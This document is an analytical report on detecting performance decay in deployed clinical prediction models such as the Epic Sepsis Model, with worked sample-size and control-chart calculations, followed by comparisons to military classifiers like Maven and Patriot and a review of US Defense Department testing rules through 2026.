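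The first stage can detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, the third column of the earlier table, only if it includes outcomes. Dolin and colleagues propose such a test but acknowledge that outcomes are often late, costly or unavailable. For example, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% takes about 300 true cases from before the change and 300 from after it, for an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A hospital with 25 cases a month would need a year of data for each period. Showing that the fall exceeded a τ of, say, five percentage points would take considerably more cases.

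Dolin and colleagues argue for a framework but do not test it. They suggest that hospitals could need fewer outcomes if they chose which patients to follow up most closely. Such a sample would need careful weighting, because patients chosen for their unusual predictions would not represent everyone else.

### Decay in one group of patients

A model's average accuracy can hide a serious loss of accuracy in a minority of patients. But when hundreds of groups are checked, some will look worse by chance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT, which divides the data in two. It uses the first part to find a group in which the model seems to have become much worse, and the second part to test whether the decline is real. The user decides beforehand how large the group and the decline must be to matter.

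SHIFT tests separately whether the decline comes from a change in the patients or in the relation between inputs and outcome. If it finds a large decline, it then looks for a few inputs that could explain it. The method requires outcomes from both periods or places.

In simulations with 8,000 patients in each of two datasets, the data changed for only one group of patients. When the relation between inputs and outcome changed, SHIFT detected the change in only 56% of runs, even with thousands of outcomes, and an MMD test detected it in 6%. The tests used a 5% significance level, so the MMD test did no better than chance. When the patients themselves changed, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of runs and the MMD test in 46%.

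The researchers also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned readmission. They had trained the model at an academic hospital and then used it at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Average accuracy was 6.1% lower at the second hospital, but 15.4% lower in a group that made up 42% of the patients there. If that group was equally common at both hospitals, it accounted for all of the average decline.

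SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as the input most likely to explain the loss. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had counted these visits differently when extracting the data. After the researchers corrected the count, the change in patients no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group. The comparison was between hospitals, not over time, but a hospital could cause the same error by changing how it counts visits.

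## What monitoring would have caught in the documented cases

Most of the documented failures were large enough that much simpler checks could have revealed them. The calculations below are reconstructed from published figures and do not appear in the studies. They also benefit from hindsight, because a hospital choosing its checks in 2018 did not know which failures would occur.

### Less than a week of patients at Michigan

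Patel and colleagues note that Epic reported version 1's AUROC only as a range. At Michigan, the model's AUROC was 0.63, which is 0.13 below even the bottom of that range, 0.76.

Suppose the hospital had tested whether its AUROC was below 0.76, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a true value of 0.63. The 0.13 difference between these values must then be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, so the standard error can be no larger than 0.13 / 2.487 = 0.052.

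Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC, here called *A*:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁ × *n*₀)

There are *n*₁ patients with sepsis and *n*₀ without, and *A* is the AUROC. *Q*₁ is the chance that two random patients with sepsis both score higher than one random patient without it, roughly *A* / (2 − *A*). *Q*₂ is the chance that one random patient with sepsis scores higher than two random patients without it, roughly 2*A*² / (1 + *A*). For an AUROC of 0.63, *Q*₁ is 0.460 and *Q*₂ is 0.487.

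At Michigan's sepsis rate of 6.6%, 35 patients with sepsis come with about 492 without:

SE² = (0.233 + 34 × 0.063 + 491 × 0.090) / (35 × 492) = 0.0027, so SE = 0.052

The hospital therefore needed about 35 sepsis cases. For all 2,552 cases in the 2021 validation, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.618 to 0.642, which agrees with the published 0.62 to 0.64.

That validation covered about 120 hospital stays a day, eight of them with sepsis. The table shows how long it would take to accumulate each number of cases at this rate and at a smaller hospital with 25 cases a month.

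| Comparison | Sepsis cases | All stays | Time at Michigan | Time at the smaller hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True AUROC 0.63, claimed 0.76 | 35 | 530 | 4–5 days | 6 weeks |
| True AUROC 0.72, claimed 0.76 | 340 | 5,100 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Fall from 0.80 to 0.78, earlier value known exactly | 1,200 | 18,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| Fall from 0.80 to 0.78, both values measured | 2,300 per period | 35,000 per period | 10 months per period | 8 years per period |

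The second row uses the best result among the nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied. Even with that result, a hospital of Michigan's size could have shown within two months that the model fell short of Epic's range.

A small decline is far harder to detect than a large one, because the number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, found that detecting a difference of 0.02 between two tests on the same patients took 909 to 3,709 participants per group, while a difference of 0.10 took 36 to 142. A small hospital is unlikely to detect a slight fall in AUROC before the model, the software or the definition of sepsis changes.

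The calculation assumes that patients are independent of one another, which is reasonable over a few days but less so over months, because some patients return. It also assumes complete records, which take longer to accumulate than admissions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024), the larger Michigan study, reports that a quarter of patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for more than 21 days. Leaving out these long-stay patients would bias the test towards milder cases. The label also used diagnosis codes, so the hospital would probably have had its answer about a month after launch rather than in five days.

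The monitoring test would have failed if it had counted scores up to discharge, however many patients it included, because those scores made the model look accurate. Kamran and colleagues found that version 1 flagged 79% of sepsis cases when they counted scores up to discharge, 38% when they stopped once the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 20% when they stopped at the first sign of treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

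### The surge in alerts

Wong and colleagues' weekly counts from 24 hospitals can be used to reconstruct a control chart for the spring of 2020. Its upper limits are three standard deviations above the average of the eight weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the eight weeks | 9.0% | 921 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 points | 42 |
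| Upper limit | 10.3% | 1,047 |
| Week starting on the day of the first case | 9.4% | 921 |
| Week starting 7 days later | 10.6% (alarm) | 911 |
| Week starting 14 days later | 15.2% (alarm) | 1,042 |
| Week starting 21 days later | 20.5% (alarm) | 1,363 (alarm) |

A weekly figure is complete only when the week ends, so the chart of shares would have raised an alarm on day 14 and the chart of counts on day 28. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first case. The chart of shares would therefore have given one to two weeks' notice, while the chart of counts would have given none.

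The count missed its limit by five alerts in the week starting on day 14, so this result depends on how one sets the limits. *Sense and sensibility*, an evaluation of control chart rules, explains that limits are usually calculated from variation within samples. With one value a week, the usual substitute is the average change between successive weeks. This gives tighter limits of 9.9% for the share and 1,009 for the count. The count then crosses its limit a week earlier, and the share crosses in the same week as before.

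The first alarm would have been easy to misread. The share rose that week only because patient numbers fell, and an investigation would have found the model working much as before.

Pooling 24 hospitals also smooths out chance variation that each would have seen on its own chart. The average hospital had about 420 patients. If 9% of them have an alert on a given day, chance alone gives that share a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Averaging over a week would reduce this to 0.5 points if the days were independent, but many patients stay for several days, so the reduction would be smaller. The chart's upper limit would therefore lie between 10.6% and 13.2%. A hospital that followed the pooled pattern would probably have missed the rise to 10.6% and caught the rise to 15.2% on day 21, at most a week before the pause.

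### A new set of codes

American hospitals switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes on 1 October 2015, but nine inputs in the Boston reconstruction of Epic's model still depended on the old edition. A check for missing or unfamiliar values would have found the problem on the first day.

If 10% of patients normally have a diabetes code and 120 new patients arrive in a day, the chance that none of them has the code is 0.9¹²⁰, or about 3 in a million. To detect such a change, a program need only count how often each input appears and list any codes absent from the training data. The same check would have detected the 2008 software change in Boston. It would also find lost data connections, which *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* lists as a separate hazard after launch.

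The check has to use codes as staff enter them. If a model draws on a patient's whole history, old codes will still supply some inputs for returning patients, so the loss will look gradual.

Translating the old codes into new ones does not remove the problem. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) describes a network trained on insurance claims up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in patients with coronary artery disease. The researchers had converted all the codes to the new edition, but the AUROC still fell, slowly at first and then rapidly between October and December 2015. Some codes had become about twice as common after the switch, and 3% of the old codes had no equivalent.

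A missing-value check would not detect a code that doubles in frequency. If the code normally appears in 5% of patients, a control chart with a three-standard-deviation limit would signal above 11% for one day's 120 patients, so it would often miss a rise to 10% on a single day. For a week's 840 patients the limit is 7.3%, and the chart would almost certainly detect the change.

The date of the switch was public, so the simplest precaution was to mark it on a calendar. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that monitoring teams follow hospital announcements to prepare for planned changes.

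### Missing tests and falling death rates

At the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, the share of appointments without recent blood tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. With about 10,000 appointments a month, the standard deviation from chance alone would be only 0.4 points, and the rise was about 17 times that. Repeat visits by the same patients make the true variation greater, but a monthly chart of missing results would still have shown the rise clearly, without anyone waiting 180 days to learn which patients had died.

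Monitoring EuroSCORE required data on outcomes, which surgeons were already recording. British and Irish hospitals performed roughly 2,500 heart operations a month. At the start of the period, in 2001, the model predicted about 140 deaths a month, and about 102 patients died. The standard deviation of the monthly count is about 11.5 deaths, so a typical month would already have been more than three standard deviations below the prediction and outside the limits.

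A single hospital performing 700 operations a year would have expected 39 deaths and seen 29. It would have needed about two years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What monitoring could not have settled

None of these checks could have settled the disagreement between Epic and the Michigan researchers over what counts as sepsis. If the hospital had used Epic's billing-based definition, the model might well have passed the five-day test. The chosen definition also needs monitoring. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* points out that labels based on discharge codes are likely to be more vulnerable to new coding policies than labels based on laboratory values.

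The chart of alerts would not have shown whether the extra alerts in 2020 were false. To find out, clinicians would have had to review flagged patients from before and after the surge. If 12% of alerts were true before the surge, clinicians would have needed to review about 280 patients from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 6%. That is a lot of work for a hospital in its first wave of COVID-19. Pausing the alerts was defensible without this review, because nurses could not have handled the volume even if the alerts were correct.

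An alarm also does not ensure that anyone will act. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews with people who work on clinical AI, most of whose institutions or research groups used ad hoc monitoring methods. One informatics chief recalled that their hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, then began checking its models once a year. A physician at another large centre called its practice "pretty elementary". Staff there check a tool's accuracy some time after launch and compare it with the published figure.

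That simple comparison would have exposed version 1 at Michigan. It fails only if nobody makes it or nobody has the authority to act on a bad result. Feng and colleagues propose a dedicated hospital team for monitoring and expect it to share the work with the model's vendor. They also note that a vendor has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product.

### The cost of false alarms

The main objection to more monitoring is that it would send more alerts to staff who already get too many from the model. *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks* gives the standard false alarm rate for limits at three standard deviations, which is 0.27% of points, or about one in 370. A hospital with 100 weekly charts, one for each input of its models, would have about 14 false alarms a year. Seasonal illness and other ordinary variation would add to them.

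Many alarms will also detect real changes in the data that don't affect the model's accuracy. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that predicts blood culture results in emergency patients. The model's monthly accuracy stayed within the limits set for it, while the share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its own limits.

*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for clinical risk models, tested alarm limits of four, six and eight standard deviations on artificial changes in data. Wider limits gave fewer false alarms but longer delays and more missed changes. At six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from runs that used one of the three random seeds, and seven of the eight missed changes came from runs that used another. The same limit was too sensitive for some samples and not sensitive enough for others, and *KAISEN* recommends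 no default. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) similarly finds that the behaviour of cumulative-sum charts depends on a hospital's number of patients and its normal failure rate.

The objection is strong against charting everything, but weaker against the checks that would have caught the cases above, because those checks are so few. Under the same assumptions, four weekly charts for one model would give about one false alarm every two years, and each alarm would take an analyst some hours. By comparison, Version 1 itself produced about 19 false alerts a day at Michigan. A hospital with many inputs can chart only those with the most influence on the score, or combine them into one measure, as Feng and colleagues suggest.

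How often to check depends on the failure. A radiology programme described in *State of the AI* (2026) checks for technical faults daily and for data drift weekly. Accuracy needs a longer interval because the labels can arrive late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an accuracy monitor received its labels after a month's delay. By the end of a simulated period of about five weeks, hardly any labels had arrived and the monitor had raised no alarm.

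The delays below are for a hospital of Michigan Medicine's size unless the table states otherwise.

| Failure | Cheapest adequate check | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Poor accuracy from the first day | One comparison of early scores with outcomes, against the maker's lowest figure | 5 days of admissions, then about a month for finished records |
| Sudden surge in alerts | Weekly chart of the share of patients with an alert | 2 to 3 weeks after the first COVID-19 case |
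| Input lost through a new code or broken connection | Daily count of missing and unfamiliar values | 1 day |
| Input that changes in frequency | Weekly chart of the most influential inputs | 1 week |
| Patients who stop having tests | Monthly share of patients without recent results | 1 month |
| Outcome that becomes rarer | Running total of predicted minus observed events | 1 to 2 months with national data, about 2 years at one heart surgery centre |
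| Fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78 | Repeated accuracy tests with one fixed definition | 5 months if the earlier value is certain, otherwise 10 months after a 10-month baseline |

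## What the hospital cases suggest for military classifiers

A military classifier is a program that sorts sensor data into categories such as tank, truck, aircraft or missile. Like a sepsis alert, it works from incomplete measurements, and people may act on its output within minutes. Its results are easier to check in some military tasks than in others.

One task for military classifiers is finding objects in surveillance images. The US Department of Defense began Project Maven to do this in about 2017. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

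In air defence, a classifier identifies tracks, the paths of objects that a radar follows. MIT Technology Review reports that the computers of the American Patriot system show their results as icons on a screen. Patriot also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them.

Missile-warning software sorts signals from satellites and radars. An infrared sensor in orbit can detect large fires and sunlight reflected from clouds as well as the hot exhaust of rockets, so operators need to tell the rockets from the rest. Little is public about how accurate these systems are, so they appear below mainly in calculations.

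None of the military sources compares these programs with hospital models. The comparisons below are inferences from the clinical evidence, and the calculations are reconstructions that do not appear in the sources.

### Accuracy under changed conditions

*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy reportedly fell to about 30%. These 2024 figures come from press reports, and a single percentage does not show how often the program marked a vehicle that was not there.

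The drop in accuracy in snow reflects poor transportability rather than decay. All US military commands now have Maven, and its use has moved from deserts to the South China Sea, according to The Wire China's interview with Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project. The sepsis models' results at different hospitals suggest that Maven needs to be tested in each new region.

The US Air Force had a similar experience with an experimental target-recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile, and it performed well in perfect conditions. After a small change in conditions, it was right only about 25% of the time. *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (Slashdot,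 2021) quotes Simpson as saying that the program was still 90% confident and that the training data was at fault.

This was a severe failure of calibration. A chart of the program's confidence would not have revealed it, but testing the program on five missiles in known positions probably would have. A program with 90% accuracy would have less than a 1% chance of identifying two or fewer of the five, while a program with 25% accuracy would have a 90% chance.

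Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions". Defense One reported on a test of an experimental program, so its account is not evidence that a classifier in military use failed.

The Patriot errors of 2003 did happen in war. On 23 March, a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery's inexperienced crew mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the Royal Air Force's inquiry found a combination of causes, including the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the autonomous operation of the batteries and the lack of an identification signal from the Tornado.

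On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the battery notified the air defence headquarters, which also labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Patriot missiles then shot down the jet, and its pilot died.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, published a summary of its review. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the review still called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, out of eleven apparent shootdowns in total. The article also describes a third error, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter bombed the radar.

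A classifier can produce such a result while making very few errors. Suppose a system tracks 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles, recognises every missile, and mistakes only one flight in 5,000 for a missile. Its specificity is 99.98%, but 2 of the 12 objects it classifies as missiles are friendly aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, made a related point by asking why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all during the war in Iraq, when almost every aircraft in the sky was American or British.

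The identification problem predated 2003. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that nobody had ever mustered enough support for a robust fix. This is the closest parallel to the Epic Sepsis Model, in that people knew about the weakness before the accidents and did not remove it.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a more recent case with a different kind of failure, a strike on a school for which US investigators considered American forces probably responsible. According to the article, the causes were ageing target databases and a missed note that identified the site as a school. The article doesn't suggest that a classifier misread an image. A program can identify a building correctly and still direct a strike at the wrong place if the record of the building's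 use is out of date. Checking the age of each record before a strike would address this more directly than testing the classifier, just as counting missing codes was the direct way to find the lost inputs in Boston.

### The conditions that helped hospitals

The hospitals that discovered a model was performing poorly treated many patients a day and learned their outcomes within days or weeks. Nurses saw the false alerts, and researchers had access to the records and were free to publish. The table gives estimates of how far each of these conditions holds for military classifiers.

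| Condition | Objects in images | Tracks in air defence | Signals in missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cases a day | Yes, but perhaps few at first in a new region | Many friendly tracks, few hostile ones | Many harmless signals, almost no attacks |
| Outcome known within days | Only where people or better sensors can check | Usually for friendly aircraft | Yes for an alarm |
| Staff who see false alerts | Yes, if analysts have time | Yes, but sometimes too late | Yes, within minutes |
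| Outside researchers with data | Rarely | Partly, after accidents | Rarely |
| Open publication | Mostly through the press | Summaries after accidents | Rarely |

A test takes longer when cases are rare. Michigan could have shown the sepsis model's shortfall with about 35 cases, less than a week of admissions. Patriot shot down about nine missiles during the invasion of Iraq, so collecting 35 interceptions would take about four invasions like that one.

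Image classifiers can process more cases than people can check. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, thirty reviewers splitting the targets and working without a break would have 108 seconds for each one.

Even when the reviewers have enough time, their answers are imperfect labels, like the diagnoses that sepsis researchers rely on. If analysts are right 84% of the time, as in the Maven comparison, a program that made no errors would agree with them only 84% of the time, so scoring it against their answers would underrate it.

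In air defence, a mistaken attack on a friendly aircraft comes to light sooner. Many people believed almost immediately that a Patriot had shot down the Navy jet, and US Central Command later confirmed it. But explaining such an error takes longer, and the British and American investigation of the Tornado's loss lasted more than a year.

Many military systems rely on a person to catch false identifications. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force leader named Cropsey argues that narrow uses of AI let operators question results that look wrong. Ukrainian drone makers told Military Times that, to protect civilians, a human operator always makes the final decision to strike.

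Michigan's experience suggests that this safeguard works much better against false alerts than against missed cases. Suppose an image program finds 60 of 100 vehicles and analysts confirm all 60. The analysts' records will show no errors by the program, because nobody looked for the other 40.

A second check also helps less if it depends on the same information. If a battery and its headquarters each mistake one friendly track in 100 for a missile, and their errors are independent, both will misidentify one friendly track in 10,000. If the headquarters always repeats the battery's error, both will misidentify one in 100. In the case of the Navy jet, the second check did not prevent the shot, though the account does not establish why the battery and its headquarters made the same mistake.

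Outside researchers have far less access to military systems than they had at Michigan. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, said officials could not comment on any particular weapon system. The full Patriot review is classified, but SpaceNews reports from the public summary that the systems had too much autonomy and that their friend-or-foe identification performed poorly.

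That summary appeared about 21 months after the last shootdown, a delay close to that of the 2021 Michigan study. But earlier publication might have changed little for Patriot, because the people responsible for the system already knew about the problem.

### What a thousand quiet days show

Missile warning differs most from hospital practice because almost every day passes without the event that the system exists to detect. Suppose that a warning system runs for 1,000 days with no attack and no false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is *p* each day and the days are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest value of *p* that would still produce it 5% of the time follows from:

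(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003

With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate is therefore no higher than about 0.3% a day, or roughly one alarm a year.

The quiet period provides no information about how many attacks the system would miss, because without attacks there are no true cases from which to calculate sensitivity. A system that detects 99% of attacks, one that detects 10%, and one with a disconnected sensor would all have a record of no missed attacks.

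To estimate sensitivity, testers need recorded signals from real launches or realistic simulated ones. They can feed these into the system and count how many it recognises. The table shows what they could conclude if the system recognised every one.

| Test signals, all recognised | Lowest sensitivity compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
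| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Testing with one signal a day would thus provide strong evidence from 1,000 otherwise uninformative days, but only about attacks that resemble the test signals. Signals inserted into the software also don't test the satellite's sensor. Other countries' missile tests and space launches can test the sensor, because they produce real heat at times that other sources can often confirm. But they differ from an attack in which many missiles are launched at once from unfamiliar places.

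Even with a false-alarm rate below the 0.3% limit, nearly all alarms could be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years, and the system detects every attack. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3% a day, about one alarm in 300 would be real. If the false-alarm rate were a hundred times lower, one alarm in four would be real, but 1,000 days are too few to tell which rate is correct. Operators therefore need independent evidence, such as a second type of sensor, before they trust an alarm.

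The bound applies only to conditions like those of the 1,000 days. In a crisis, jamming, extra flights and unusual launches could change the false-alarm rate. Hospitals had a mild version of this problem in 2020, when no one could have predicted from eight stable weeks of sepsis alerts how many the model would produce during the pandemic.

### Opponents, secrecy and staged targets

The patients and codes in hospital records changed without anyone trying to deceive the model. A military opponent can choose the most damaging change and when to make it. Suppose a program marks 100 objects a week as tanks, of which 90 are real. If the opponent hides half of those tanks and puts out 45 convincing decoys, the program will still mark 100 objects with the same confidence, but only 45 will be tanks, so its PPV will have halved. Monitoring that covers only inputs and outputs may not detect anything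 unusual.

Hospitals usually know that new clinical guidelines or codes are coming, but an opponent can keep a decoy or a jamming method unused until the day of an attack. A classifier's past accuracy is then a poor guide to how it will perform, however carefully the armed force measured it. An opponent could instead cause repeated false alarms until tired operators ignore or mute the system, as some hospital staff do with sepsis alerts.

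Secrecy is easier to justify in the military than in hospitals, because if a military published that its classifier fails in snow, an opponent would know when to move its tanks. But this does not justify keeping the result from the units that use the classifier. The delays in hospitals suggest that the people who measured a weakness, those who use the system and those who can withdraw it all need the same figures. A team with security clearance from outside the program could test the classifier, as university researchers tested the sepsis model.

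Armed forces can also test a classifier on targets they have set up themselves, such as old tanks parked in a field, whereas hospitals cannot give patients sepsis to test an alarm. Because the testers know the right answers in advance, they don't have to rely on an analyst's opinion, and nobody's response to an alert can alter the outcome. For example, testers could set out 19 vehicles and conclude that accuracy had fallen from 60% if the classifier identified seven or fewer. This test would have an 82% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, the size of drop reported for Maven in snow, and a 3.5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy were still 60%.

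Testing on nineteen vehicles in one field on one snowy morning would provide weaker evidence than this arithmetic implies, because whatever hides one vehicle may hide them all. Testers would need to spread the vehicles over different sites, sensors and weather. The Air Force's experience also shows that a successful test can be narrow, since a small change ruined the program's accuracy.

Exercises also allow fair comparisons without the risk that comes with withholding alerts from real patients. Two teams of analysts, one with the program and one without it, can search images in which the testers know every vehicle's position. For air defence, testers can use simulators that present a Patriot battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

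Finally, a military chain of command can order every unit to stop using a program, whereas health care organisations each decided for themselves when to replace the first Epic Sepsis Model. But an order to withdraw a system is only useful if the units can manage without it. Switching off Patriot in 2003 would have left troops exposed to missiles that it was shooting down. Coyle argued instead that if the system could not tell missiles from aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules for firing.

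### What US rules require after fielding

The Pentagon's own rules require it to monitor some of its systems, whereas no American regulator requires hospitals to measure how well a sepsis score like Epic's works. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that select targets themselves or help an operator select them. The part of the department that owns such a weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for collecting data after fielding. When the software changes, testers must check that critical safety features have not become worse.

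Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that there is a system to monitor changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A modified version needs a new review if its environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ too much for the earlier approval to cover it. This new review resembles the local test that clinical researchers want before a hospital starts using a model.

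The directive has wide exceptions, and they affect all the examples here:

- It does not apply to systems that are not weapons. An image classifier that only supplies intelligence and a missile-warning system would therefore seem to fall outside it.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden attacks need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects such as missiles or aircraft. Patriot seems to fit this description when it protects an airfield. The general duty to monitor still applies, but the three officials do not have to confirm that a monitoring regime is in place.
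- Weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected need no senior review either, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) later closed part of this gap. It covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons, and mentions missile defence. It requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when a fielded system must be retested. Test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also keep an independent test dataset that the developer never sees, with examples unlike the training data.

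Those provisions would have helped hospitals, which often had no independent measurement from before launch. But the manual does not set a maximum interval between checks, a minimum number of cases or an acceptable loss of accuracy. Each program defines its own criteria, so a program could comply with a plan too weak to find a failure. Similarly, an American hospital could answer in a survey that it monitors its models even if its checks are too weak to find a failure.

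The Department of Defense acknowledges, on a page about its *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that suitable methods and tools are still emerging.

In a 2023 report on Air Force AI, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, write that how much testing is enough depends as much on a system's future users as on its developers and testers. They add that users will judge the system against performance before the AI arrived. This comparison is more useful than checking only whether a program's accuracy has declined. A classifier that stays at 60% accuracy for years would pass that check, even if the analysts it replaced were right 84% of the time. To make the comparison, a unit has to record how well its people do before the program arrives, because their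 performance without it becomes difficult to measure once they use it every day.

### What changed by 2026

In 2025, the department added guidance on testing earlier in development. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. The September guidebook treats Directive 3000.09 as current policy.

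The larger change came on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced an earlier memorandum on AI in national security and ordered faster adoption. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. CSIS also argues for treating the chain of software and sensors that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring image classifiers like Maven under the directive.

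Yearly review could help if it uses results from the field, because testing methods and opponents both change quickly. It could also weaken the rules faster. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as reversing multiple Biden administration oversight requirements. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops, allies and partners if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

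The 90 days ended on 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and the department does not appear to have published a new version since. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to the rules, though that may soon change.

The memorandum still requires testing. It gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including methods for testing systems already in service. It also calls for contracts that prevent a company from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Such contracts would help anyone measuring decay, because an unannounced update makes results from different months hard to compare. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers unintentional losses of performance,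 but none of its published orders uses the term.

The 2024 test manual excludes generative AI, the type behind chatbots, until testing procedures mature. Its requirements for drift detection and independent test data therefore do not yet apply to many of the advanced commercial models that the White House wants broadly available to national security staff without delay. This gap in testing may grow as adoption speeds up.

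The Pentagon's latest plans would make measured performance more important. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on a letter of 19 October from two leaders of Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. They write that the department will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. If the department follows through, it could remove a poor classifier much faster than hospitals replaced the first Epic model. Exercises would provide better evidence of missed targets than combat would, because staff can count every target they staged, whereas combat records mainly show the targets that a system found.
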